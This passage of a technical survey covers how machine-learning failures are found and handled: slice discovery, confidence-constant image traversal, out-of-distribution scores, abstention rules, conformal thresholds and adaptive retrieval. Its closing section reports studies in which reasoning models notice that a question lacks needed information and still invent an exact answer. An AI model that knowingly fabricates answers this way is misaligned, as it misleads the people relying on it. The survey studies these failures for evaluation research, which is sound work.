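Kim uses a version of this idea in a framework that describes a pick-and-place task by eight properties, including the object's mass, its friction and the number of obstacles. Kim first ran 20,000 evenly spread trials, half on each of two robot arms. For one arm, he then divided the range of each continuous property into ten bins, kept those with a success rate between 30 and 70 percent, and ran 10,000 more trials where the kept ranges overlapped. The success rate rose from 33.3 percent in the first stage to 63.9 percent in the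 second, so the extra trials fell in the zone between reliable success and reliable failure.

A smooth model can then fill in cells that nobody tested. Kim fitted a logistic regression, which gives this friction for a 50 percent chance of success with an object of m kilograms:

friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

The result is 0.56 for half a kilogram, 0.82 for one kilogram and 2.59 for two kilograms. The last value is more than twice the highest friction tested, so the formula predicts that the arm will usually fail with two kilograms at any friction in the tested range. The regression's AUROC for predicting failures was 0.780, which leaves much of the variation unexplained.

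Looking at one property at a time can miss a failure that depends on two. Suppose distance and rain each have ten levels, and a model always fails when both are at their highest level and never fails otherwise. Its success rate at the greatest distance, averaged over the ten rain levels, is still 90 percent. A search limited to bins with success rates of 30 to 70 percent would therefore miss the failure.

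Smooth models assume that neighbouring cells behave alike. That is reasonable for distance, but a smooth curve would blur the sudden drop caused by a service that shrinks every photo above a fixed size, or the jump that can occur when a tokeniser splits two almost identical numbers very differently.

A Gaussian process is a more flexible model that also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. It treats the error rates in different cells as correlated random quantities. Suppose we expect an error rate of 10 percent in each of two neighbouring cells, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the two rates have a correlation of 0.8. If many samples show that the first cell's rate is 50 percent, the prediction for the second rises to 10 + 0.8 × 40 = 42 percent, and its standard deviation falls to 12 points.

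Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, use such a process to choose test inputs for generative models. An input stays on the list of possible failures while

μ + βσ ≥ λ

where μ is the predicted severity of the error, σ its standard deviation, λ the threshold for a failure and β sets how cautious the search is. With β = 1 and λ = 50 percent, the second cell stays on the list, because 42 + 12 is 54. The method learns the correlations from other models' results on the same questions, or from the similarity of the questions' embeddings.

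Huang and colleagues needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to estimate a model's overall performance to within 1 percent. But dividing the 590,000 samples by 65 would be wrong, because an average over a whole benchmark is much easier to estimate than 10,000 separate rates. The method assumes that the new model's strengths and weaknesses follow the same pattern as those of earlier models. It gives no estimate when it has fewer than three similar models to learn from, but it could still miss a weakness that only the new model has.

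Guided search can also perform poorly when it has few failures to learn from. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) tested a robot's grasping and recorded each result only as a success or failure. One method that used a learned model to choose the tests did about as well as random sampling. The paper attributes this to too little exploration, which left the method dependent on the few failures in its initial data.

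### Letting the errors suggest the properties

A grid contains only the properties that somebody thought of. Slice discovery starts from the errors and looks for what they have in common.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search the model's last hidden layer for a region where its loss is high. Each input i, with vector x_i, receives a weight that falls with its distance from a centre μ:

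k_i = max(1 − τ‖x_i − μ‖², 0)

The method adjusts the centre μ and the width, set by τ, to maximize the weighted average loss. The weights must add up to at least a set minimum, such as 2 percent of the dataset, so that the region cannot shrink to a few outliers. After finding one region, the method reduces the losses there and searches again.

For a model that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the first region contained reviews in Spanish. The model had learned from English sentences and consistently classified the Spanish ones as negative. Listing the reviews with the highest loss would not have revealed this, because almost all of those were mislabeled, such as a scathing review with a high star rating.

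*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses vectors from a second encoder. For photographs this is CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space. Domino fits a mixture of clusters, each with its own distribution of vectors, true labels and model predictions, so a cluster tends to contain similar images with the same kind of error. To name a cluster, it subtracts the average vector of the cluster's most common class from the cluster's average vector and picks the phrase whose vector best matches the difference.

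The researchers tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew which group a model did badly on. It found the group in 36 percent of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its first choice of name for the group was the right word or a synonym in 35 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the type of group. Because Domino missed most of the known weaknesses, an empty result from such a tool is poor evidence that a model has none.

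Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a direction instead of a cluster. For each class, they train a linear classifier on CLIP vectors to separate the images the model gets right from those it gets wrong. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary runs from easy images to hard ones. They tested this on a model that classified faces as old or young and had been trained mostly on older men and younger women. Older women and younger men made up 33 percent of the test data but 89 percent of the images the method flagged as likely errors. One direction per class can describe one pattern of failure well, but a class with two unrelated weaknesses would need more than one direction.

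*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works only on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then compute the answer from them. It finds the concepts that most affect the wrong answers and clusters the errors by their logits for these concepts. The table compares it with Domino, Spotlight and GEORGE, a 2020 method that clusters each class in the model's own representation. The number before the slash is the percentage of a slice's ten most typical images that belong to the known group, and the number after it is the percentage for the whole slice.

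| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | Spotlight | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on misleading backgrounds | 72 / 17 | 22 / 13 | 5 / 4 | 78 / 70 |
| Faces | 63 / 45 | 49 / 17 | 0 / 9 | 92 / 66 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors | 70 / 51 | 83 / 69 | 20 / 10 | 82 / 76 |
| Sums of two digits | 44 / 20 | 17 / 9 | 5 / 1 | 95 / 90 |

On the birds, the most typical images in Domino's slice mostly came from the right group, but that group made up only 17 percent of the slice. The slice's accuracy, if entered in the map, would therefore mainly reflect other images. CB-SLICE did better on both figures, but it had an advantage because the concept labels for the birds included the backgrounds that caused the errors. Without labels for the relevant concept, it could not name the failure.

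The concepts also help distinguish kinds of failure. On the sums, Konforti and colleagues found a slice in which the model read a 3 on the right as a 2, which suggests that some 3s and 2s had nearly the same representation. In another slice, the model recognised both digits but got the sum wrong because it had rarely seen that combination in training. Better vectors would help with the misread 3s, and more training examples of the rare combination would help with the wrong sums.

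Slice discovery can find only what its dataset contains. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which studies image generators, points out that fixed datasets cover some concepts much better than others, and it generates its own tests instead. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to produce questions about increasingly fine visual details until a vision-language model fails.

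### Errors that hide among right answers

Searching the model's own vectors can miss errors when those vectors are degraded, because inputs the model gets wrong can share a vector with many it gets right. In the earlier example, 980 frames of empty road and 20 with a distant pedestrian share one vector, and their average loss is 0.098. In another region, where the model is always right with 80 percent confidence, the average loss is 0.22. Spotlight would rank the second region as the bigger problem, even though the model makes no errors there.

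Domino partly avoids this problem by using labels. It can group the frames whose true label is "pedestrian" and whose answer is "No" even if their vectors match those of empty roads. But if the vectors are all the same, Domino can't use them to find what the 20 frames have in common, such as distance or dusk.

A second encoder may have kept such differences because it was trained differently. When Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced CLIP's vectors with those of the classifier under test, the share of correct images among the top ten fell by nearly 15 percentage points on photographs. The gap was much smaller when the classifier had learned to rely on a misleading feature, presumably because its vectors had to contain that feature. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues give another reason to avoid the model's own vectors. A network can memorise the few examples of older women in its training set, and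 may then represent them very differently from older women outside that set.

CLIP might still miss the distant pedestrian, who may barely affect its single vector for the whole image. *GH-ESD* (2025) argues that slice discovery for object detectors has to consider individual objects and their positions. An engineer could encode a crop around each labelled pedestrian, or skip the encoder and sort the errors by labelled distance.

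### What people conclude from a slice

Somebody still has to look at the images in a slice and work out which property to add to the map. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people get this right. Fifteen computer science students looked at slices of 20 photographs from an object detection task and wrote 180 hypotheses about where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected new photographs that matched each description, and counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general.

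They found enough photographs to check 136 of the hypotheses. Of those based on Domino's slices, 73 percent were correct, compared with 49 percent for PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method, and 35 percent for a random selection of errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random selection was statistically significant.

A slice that looked convincing was no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, 60 percent of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61 percent for all slices from the two methods. All three people who saw a slice agreed on its meaning in only 25 percent of cases.

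Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods mislead people by selecting only errors. Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 180 of 200 snowy photographs. A slice of the 20 failures would suggest that the detector does not work in snow, although its accuracy there is 90 percent. Treating a slice as a suggestion for a new axis, and then measuring new samples with and without the property, avoids this mistake. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), on medical images, similarly counts an attribute as a source of error only if the error rate is much higher with it than without it.

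### Following a constant confidence

Another kind of search starts from an input on which the model is confident and looks for very different inputs with the same confidence. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called Level Set Traversal. The method changes a source image, such as a goose, step by step until it looks like a target image, such as a Scottish terrier, while the model still classifies it as a goose.

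At each step, the method computes the difference Δ between the target and the current image, and the gradient g, the direction in which the loss for "goose" rises fastest. Moving at right angles to g leaves the loss almost unchanged, so the method removes the part of Δ that points along g and takes a step in the remaining direction:

x_new = x + η(Δ − (g · Δ / ‖g‖²) g)

where η sets the length of the step. With two pixels, if Δ is (3, 4) and g is (1, 0), the method drops the 3 and moves along (0, 4). It then adds a small correction that raises the confidence, to make up for any loss caused by the curvature of the surface, and stops if the confidence falls too far below its starting value. There is plenty of room to move. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and keeping the confidence constant rules out only one direction at each step.

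The researchers tried about 1,000 ImageNet source images with five targets each. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the most altered value in each final image differed from the target by at most 4.6 percent of the pixel range on average. Even along the straight line between the source and the final image, the average confidence in the source's class was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the source itself.

Training against adversarial attacks, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes, enlarged some of these regions. The researchers drew triangles with a source image and two final images as corners, then measured the share of each triangle where the network's confidence was no more than 0.1 below its confidence on the source. That share averaged 51 percent for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 79 percent for the adversarially trained one.

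These images cannot fill cells in the map, because no camera would produce them and no named property describes them. They show that a cell's accuracy is an average over the sampled inputs, not a guarantee for every image in it. The method holds only the confidence constant, so the hidden vectors may still differ, unlike in the exact collisions that Ozbulak and colleagues constructed.

The same procedure might be more useful when applied to a simulator's settings. An engineer could start with a pedestrian at 100 metres whom the model confidently misses, then move the pedestrian closer while adjusting the light and fog to keep the model's confidence constant. The end of the path would be a candidate for the nearest pedestrian the model can confidently miss. With four settings, estimating the gradient takes about four extra runs per step.

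### Predicting failures from familiar data

All of these methods need inputs from the region where the model fails. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, ask whether a model's vectors on familiar images can predict how well it will handle new classes. They treat the vectors of each class as a cloud and measure its effective dimension D, roughly the number of directions over which it spreads, with more weight on points that matter for separating the classes. Utility, Ψ, lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds wastefully. With a cloud radius R and P classes, the number of random directions needed to keep the classes separable at least half of the time is

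N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

For two classes with R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is 11.1 when D is 10 and 8.9 when D is 8, so a lower dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate. But in networks trained on CIFAR-10, lower dimension and utility were associated with worse results on new classes, even when accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nearly the same. This is probably because these networks kept only the features that the familiar classes required. The classifier whose training never required it to tell dogs from cats is an extreme case.

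The researchers then compared pairs of published ImageNet models with the same architecture but different weights. For each pair, they trained a linear classifier on the vectors for nine new datasets. Choosing by dimension and utility gave the better weights in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 percent. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy did so in only 37 percent, although that figure appears to include pairs for which the two measures were inconclusive.

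Much of the measures' success came from one family of networks, RegNets, for which they were right in 58 of 72 comparisons, compared with only 12 of 27 for vision transformers. Their success also did not extend to familiar images that had been blurred, made noisy or otherwise corrupted, for which ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Because the measures give one value per model, they can help to choose which model to map, but they cannot locate the cells where it fails.

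### When a map expires

The same comparisons show how quickly a map can go out of date. In one RegNet, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0 to 79.7 percent, but accuracy at identifying car models fell from 54.0 to 40.5 percent, and at identifying aircraft from 40.4 to 23.0 percent. A team that looked only at ImageNet accuracy would have kept its old map and trusted the new model on the kinds of images where it had become worse.

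Changes outside the model can also alter the map. Vohra and Xu compared two image-size limits on the same Claude models, and the cells on a map of readable text would have shifted between the two limits even though the weights were unchanged.

Kim reports a far larger gap. One robot model succeeded in 97.65 percent of trials on LIBERO, a benchmark that runs in the simulator MuJoCo, but in none of 68 scenarios in a second simulator, Isaac Sim. However, the scenarios also differed from LIBERO's tasks, and all seven learned models in the study failed all 68, while a scripted controller passed them all. A mismatch in how the models were connected to Isaac Sim could produce the same result, so the gap may be weak evidence about how the models represent their inputs.

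A map should therefore list the versions of the model, the preprocessing and any simulator used to make it. After an update, an engineer can retest 100 cells near the old boundary with 59 samples each. These 5,900 samples are 1 percent of the number needed for the full grid, and are enough to detect a shift in the boundary but not a new weakness elsewhere. If the weights have changed, she also has to refit the probes and the reference statistics behind any distance score, because the new network may represent the same inputs at entirely different points.

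## Using the score to abstain, defer or look again

A map shows where a model tends to fail, but a running system must decide what to do with each input as it arrives. It can answer, abstain, defer to a person or another model, or look again, for example at a sharper crop. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and on the downsides of each option.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for this choice in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the top answer has a probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than c, so the system should abstain when

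p < 1 − c

The threshold is 80 percent if abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, and 99 percent if it is a hundredth as bad.

The rule minimizes average loss only if p is the true probability. In the earlier example, a model gives the same vector to 980 frames of empty road and 20 frames with a distant pedestrian, and answers "No" to all of them with 98 percent confidence. If c is 0.05, the threshold is 95 percent, so the system answers every time and its 20 errors give a total loss of 20. Abstaining on all 1,000 frames would give a loss of 50, so answering is better for this mix of frames. In the town where 30 percent of such frames contain a pedestrian, the model's confidence is still 98 percent, so the system still answers every time. Its loss per 1,000 frames is now 300, while abstaining would still give a loss of 50.

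Missing a pedestrian is also much worse than braking for an empty road. If a missed pedestrian counts as a loss of 100, answering "No" when that is 98 percent likely to be right has an expected loss of 2, so the car should slow down whenever the loss from slowing down is less than 2. It would then also slow down on the 980 empty roads, because they have the same vector as the roads with pedestrians.

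### Adding an OOD score to the rule

Confidence can also mislead when none of the model's classes is right. Suppose a picture has a 9.9 percent chance of showing a cat, a 0.1 percent chance of showing a dog and a 90 percent chance of showing something else. A classifier whose only classes are "cat" and "dog" has to divide all its probability between them, so it can assign 99 percent to "cat".

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove that a fixed confidence threshold can make arbitrarily bad decisions in such cases. They also derive the best rule for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which is to abstain when

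(1 − a − b)(1 − p) + b × r > a

Here a is the penalty for abstaining on a familiar input, b is the penalty for answering an unfamiliar one, and 1 − a − b is the penalty for a wrong answer on a familiar one. The ratio r is the input's probability among unfamiliar inputs divided by its probability among familiar ones. The rule requires more confidence for less familiar inputs. If a and b are both 0.1, it accepts an answer with 98 percent confidence when r is at most 0.84, and one with 90 percent confidence when r is at most 0.2. If b is zero, the rule reduces to Chow's with c = a/(1 − a).

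In practice, r is unknown because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore substitute an OOD score computed from familiar data. They tested this on an ImageNet classifier with test sets in which half the images were unfamiliar. They compared the rules by their risk-coverage curves, which plot selective risk (the error rate among answered inputs) against coverage (the share of inputs the system answers).

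This test counted answering an unfamiliar image as an error, weighted three times as heavily as misclassifying a familiar one. The table gives the area under the curve, so lower is better. One version of the combined rule uses the length of the part of the vector outside the main subspace, as ViM does. The other uses the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries.

| Unfamiliar images | Confidence alone | Confidence and residual | Confidence and size |
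|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.227 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.234 | 0.170 | 0.257 |
| CelebA faces | 0.241 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Colorectal tissue | 0.218 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| iNaturalist-O | 0.195 | 0.162 | 0.219 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| OpenImages-O | 0.203 | 0.215 | 0.222 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

Adding the residual helped on five sets and hurt on three, and adding the vector's size hurt on all eight. The rule is optimal only with the true r, so with a poor substitute for r it can perform worse than confidence alone. For a fully collapsed input, no score computed from the vector can be a good substitute.

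### How many alarms are right

Most deployed systems receive fewer unfamiliar inputs than familiar ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs have degraded representations, and that a detector catches 80 percent of them with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It correctly flags 80 inputs and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 14 percent of its 575 alarms are correct.

If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs were degraded, the same detector would raise 800 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so 64 percent of its alarms would be correct. With only 100 degraded inputs, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8 percent for even half of its alarms to be correct.

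If the system abstains on all 575 flagged inputs, its coverage falls to 94.25 percent. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model answers every degraded input wrongly and every sound one correctly. The selective risk then falls from 1 percent to 0.21 percent, since 20 errors remain among 9,425 answers. This is a large improvement, but avoiding 80 errors takes 575 abstentions. Abstaining is worthwhile only if an abstention does less than 14 percent as much harm as an error.

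Catching 80 percent is also optimistic. At the same false-alarm rate, normalised Mahalanobis distance missed more than a third of unfamiliar images on average, and it would probably miss a larger share of degraded inputs.

### Selective generation

An early experiment with text shows that a representation score can add information beyond a model's confidence. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise BBC articles and tested it on texts from other sources. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

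Perplexity, the natural confidence score for generated text, is lower when the model gives its own words higher probabilities. It did not help distinguish CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles (AUROC 0.424), because the model was often more confident on the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

Ren and colleagues instead averaged the last-layer vectors of each generated summary and computed the Mahalanobis distance from this average to the summaries in the training data. They subtracted its distance to a background set of summaries that the model had written for general web pages. This relative distance is high when a summary looks more like the background set than the training summaries. Its AUROC on the same articles was 0.958.

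They also asked people to rate summaries of 100 texts from each of four sources. The table shows how well each score predicted the ratings, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The combined score is the sum of the other two scores' percentile ranks.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
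| Relative distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Distance was almost no help in predicting summary quality on familiar articles, but it was the better single predictor once unfamiliar texts were included. When the researchers discarded the summaries with the worst combined scores, the remaining ones had the highest average rating at almost every abstention rate.

In a similar experiment with translation, the detector failed to flag legal texts as unfamiliar (AUROC 0.389), probably because they shared many words with the training data. This failure did no harm, because the model translated the legal texts better than any of the other unfamiliar ones, and flagging them would have caused needless abstentions.

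### Evidence from several layers

A system can also abstain by default and answer only when the representation supports one class. *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) does this with statistical tests at several layers of an image classifier. At each layer, it finds the stored examples nearest to the new input, then tests, for each pair of classes among them, whether the input is significantly closer to one class than to the other.

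Each test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference if the input were not closer to that class. The method corrects the p-values for the number of tests, averages them over layers, and doubles the average so that the result stays valid even though the layers are related. The system abstains if no class has a p-value below a chosen level, or if the input lies too far outside the region that the predicted class occupies.

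The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method accepted, so lower is better. Dziedzic and colleagues set the thresholds so that both methods accepted about 96 percent of familiar MNIST images and about 90 percent of the other familiar images.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | p-DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | NotMNIST letters | 20.0 | 18.2 |
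| MNIST digits | FashionMNIST clothing | 6.8 | 17.0 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | NotMNIST letters | 77.4 | 40.5 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | MNIST digits | 74.8 | 16.1 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 52.1 | 37.5 |
| House numbers | Traffic signs | 54.5 | 36.2 |
| Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | 16.9 | 26.9 |
| Traffic signs | House numbers | 21.4 | 28.7 |

The method did better in five of the eight tests, by a wide margin on clothing. But a strict version rejected 10 percent of ordinary digits, even though the classifier was about 99 percent accurate on them.

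A p-value below 5 percent shows only that the input lies closer to one class than to others in the network's layers. It doesn't mean that the answer has less than a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If a distant pedestrian's vector lies among those of empty roads at every layer, the wrong answer will get a low p-value.

### Training a network to predict the reward

Kang and colleagues built the choice between answering and abstaining into the training objective. In their task, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is p − 4(1 − p), which is above zero when p is above 80 percent, the same threshold as Chow's rule with c = 0.2.

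The system used a network trained to predict the reward of each option, and chose the option with the highest prediction. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class would therefore earn −3.5 points on average. As inputs grew less familiar, the predictions drifted towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the system abstained more often.

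On four image datasets, the reward-predicting network got more reward than a standard classifier, and its lead grew as the inputs changed. The standard classifier was a weak competitor because it had no confidence threshold that would have let it abstain. Kang and colleagues also tested a stronger one, which they calibrated on the unfamiliar images themselves and gave the best threshold. The reward-predicting network came fairly close to it without using those images.

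With unbalanced classes, the same drift can favour answering. If 98 percent of training frames show an empty road, always answering "No" scores 0.98 − 0.08 = 0.90 points on average, which is better than abstaining. A penalty of more than 49 points for a missed pedestrian would change this, because the average reward for "No" would then fall below zero.

### Checking a prompt before the model answers

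A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word, so a system can check the prompt's hidden states before generating an answer. Barkley and colleagues propose using their typicality score, ReSCOPED, for this check, which takes 5.4 milliseconds on Qwen3-4B. The system could then refuse a flagged prompt or send it to another model.

They illustrate this with two requests to a digital assistant, one within its scope and one outside it. They rescore each request after every token and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores for in-scope requests. The first few scores are unstable because they average only a few tokens. As more tokens arrive, the in-scope request's score settles below the threshold, while the out-of-scope request's score stays above it for most of the text.

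This is only an illustration. Barkley and colleagues did not test whether refusing the flagged prompts would reduce wrong answers, and Qwen may be able to answer some requests outside the assistant's scope. Mahalanobis distance did about as well on this model and could replace ReSCOPED in the check.

### What a conformal guarantee promises

All of these systems need a threshold, and conformal methods can set one with a statistical guarantee. Suppose an engineer has scores for 99 calibration inputs that she didn't use in training, and wants at most 5 percent of similar new inputs to score above the threshold. She sorts the scores and uses the 95th smallest as the threshold. If a new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places,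 so the chance of that is at most 5 percent.

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The guarantee holds for any model, even a badly calibrated one. For the question about the pedestrian, the set might be "No" alone or both "Yes" and "No", and the system could abstain when it contains both.

But the guarantee is an average over all inputs. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 895 of 900 frames with a near pedestrian and for 55 of 100 with a distant one. The overall rate is 95 percent, as guaranteed, even though the sets miss the right answer in almost half of the frames with a distant pedestrian. If the car then moves to a road where half of the pedestrians are distant, the sets contain the right answer for only 77 percent of frames, and no step in the procedure detects the change.

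### Moving a threshold from near to far

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) tested whether a threshold chosen under one condition still works under another. Groups of four networks detected cars in LiDAR scans, which are three-dimensional clouds of points measured with laser pulses. One uncertainty score rose when the networks' boxes overlapped less, and the other rose when their average confidence fell. Both scores came from the networks' outputs, not their internal vectors.

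The system rejected any detection whose uncertainty was above a threshold. Patel and Jung chose the threshold to limit the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames. Their method, which is related to conformal prediction, keeps this share below the limit with a stated probability. They then applied the same threshold to a different distance, type of weather or dataset.

With a limit of 10 percent, thresholds chosen on near detections let through too many wrong detections at far distance, and thresholds chosen in clear weather let through too many in rain. This happened for at least one of the two scores in at least four of five random divisions of the data. Thresholds applied in the opposite directions, from far to near and from rain to clear weather, stayed within the limit every time. The table shows the changes for one score in each case. KITTI and nuScenes are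 collections of driving recordings, each with its own group of networks.

| Change | AUROC for wrong detections | Share of detections that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

An increase in the share of detections that are wrong can by itself push the error rate among accepted detections over its limit. Suppose a threshold accepts 90 percent of right detections and 10 percent of wrong ones. If 34 percent of all detections are wrong, 5 percent of the accepted ones are wrong. If 76 percent of all detections are wrong, 26 percent of the accepted ones are wrong, even though the score separates right from wrong equally well in both cases.

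AUROC doesn't depend on how common wrong detections are, so it can stay high while more of the accepted detections are wrong. In rain, AUROC rose slightly, but the average share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9 to 17 percent. AUROC also doesn't reflect a shift in the scores themselves. The typical uncertainty of a correct detection fell from 0.23 on nuScenes to 0.12 on KITTI, so the nuScenes threshold was too lenient on KITTI. It accepted about 25 percent of wrong detections instead of 8 percent, even though AUROC was much higher on KITTI.

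Some thresholds still met a stricter limit of 1 percent after the change of condition, but they accepted at most 29 percent of the correct detections. A system can meet such a limit by rejecting nearly everything, and each correct detection it rejects is a car missing from the planning software's input. Patel and Jung therefore recommend adding a separate target for missed objects.

These results assume that all frames are independent, but neighbouring frames are not. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, they could not establish that any threshold had failed. A limit of 1 percent requires at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, but the nuScenes validation set has 150 and KITTI's has 45. Wrong detections increase substantially with distance, but Patel and Jung could not determine with their intended level of certainty which thresholds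 would fail on new roads.

The researchers also describe ways to restore a guarantee after a shift. An engineer can choose a separate threshold for each condition, but this works poorly when a condition has little data, and the system has to recognise the condition while it runs. It can get an object's distance from the detected box, but it needs a separate sensor or classifier to recognise rain. The engineer can also give more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new ones, if she knows how much more common those inputs have become. Or she can choose one threshold that passes the test in every condition. For near and far distance, this avoided the failures but rejected more correct detections at near distance than a threshold chosen for near distance alone.

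### Looking again

An alarm can trigger a second look instead of abstention. In the example with 10,000 inputs, suppose that abstaining carries a loss of 0.2, while a second look carries a loss of 0.02 and corrects 70 percent of the errors it is used on.

| Response to the 575 alarms | Cost of the response | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Abstain | 115 | 20 | 135 |
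| Look again | 11.5 | 44 | 55.5 |

Abstaining whenever the detector raises an alarm is worse here than having no detector, because most of the alarms are false. Looking again takes so little extra work that the false alarms hardly matter, as long as it rarely turns a right answer into a wrong one.

How the system should look again depends on where the information was lost. Adding crops of the image after an unsure reply helped Claude with small details, and splitting poorly trained tokens helped models spell and repeat them. Rewriting a number in a standard format can help with arithmetic. If the original input lacks the information, the system has to abstain, defer or take a new photograph.

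With long documents, a system can look again by retrieving more of the text. In *UT-ACA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model reads only a few relevant blocks of a document at a time. After each new token, a small network estimates how likely the token is to be correct, part of an "I don't know" reply, or unsupported by the text. If either of the last two is more likely than the first, the system deletes the token, retrieves more blocks and generates it again.

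This detector combines the final layer's hidden state with the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits. It also keeps a memory of earlier tokens, because one mistake can lead to others. It classified 83.4 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 55.5 percent for a threshold on the logit margin alone. The margin can mislead because it may be small when two words with similar meanings would both fit, and large when the model writes "unknown". The detector caught 89.7 percent of the uncertain tokens but also flagged about 19 percent of the correct ones. That false-alarm rate would be too high for abstention, but here a false alarm leads at most to some extra reading.

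Zhou and colleagues tested the system with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 invented biographies, extended with Wikipedia text to between 171,000 and 400,000 tokens. The table compares it with InfLLM, which retrieves a fixed number of blocks. The token counts are the average number of tokens read from the document at each step. Another language model judged whether the answers were right.

| Fixed: tokens | Fixed: accuracy | Adaptive: tokens | Adaptive: accuracy |
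|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25.8% | 123 | 45.2% |
| 256 | 51.2% | 218 | 62.2% |
| 512 | 72.3% | 498 | 74.6% |

The adaptive system helped most when the model could read very little. In the last row, its advantage was only about two biographies out of 100. It also took slightly longer at each size (103.0 seconds per document instead of 99.6 in the last row) because it sometimes had to generate a token twice.

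The gains were smaller on other material. On questions about documents of about 8,000 tokens, the adaptive system scored 26.9 while reading an average of 352 tokens, and the fixed one scored 26.8 with 512. When its maximum was halved, the adaptive system read an average of only 108 tokens and scored 14.4, while the fixed one read 256 and scored 24.3. The adaptive system's detector was trained on biographies and may have accepted too many doubtful tokens on these documents. Zhou and colleagues didn't run the complete system with the logit margin as the trigger, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the hidden states.

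### How well language models abstain unaided

Many of these methods would be unnecessary if models reliably declined to answer when they lacked the information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on 20 datasets. The questions had no known answer, left out necessary details, rested on false premises, depended on outdated information or were a matter of opinion. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training covers.

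These questions are easier in one respect than cases of silent degradation, because a careful reader can see from the text that something is missing. When a pedestrian is far away, the photo contains the answer, but the model may not represent it in a usable form.

Even so, models often answer a question after recognizing that it can't be answered. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can represent internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, describe a question about the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate falls to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the question omits the initial rate. Models often point this out in their reasoning, then assume a rate and give an exact price. When Qwen3-4B explicitly identified missing information, it still made up an answer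 more than 40 percent of the time.

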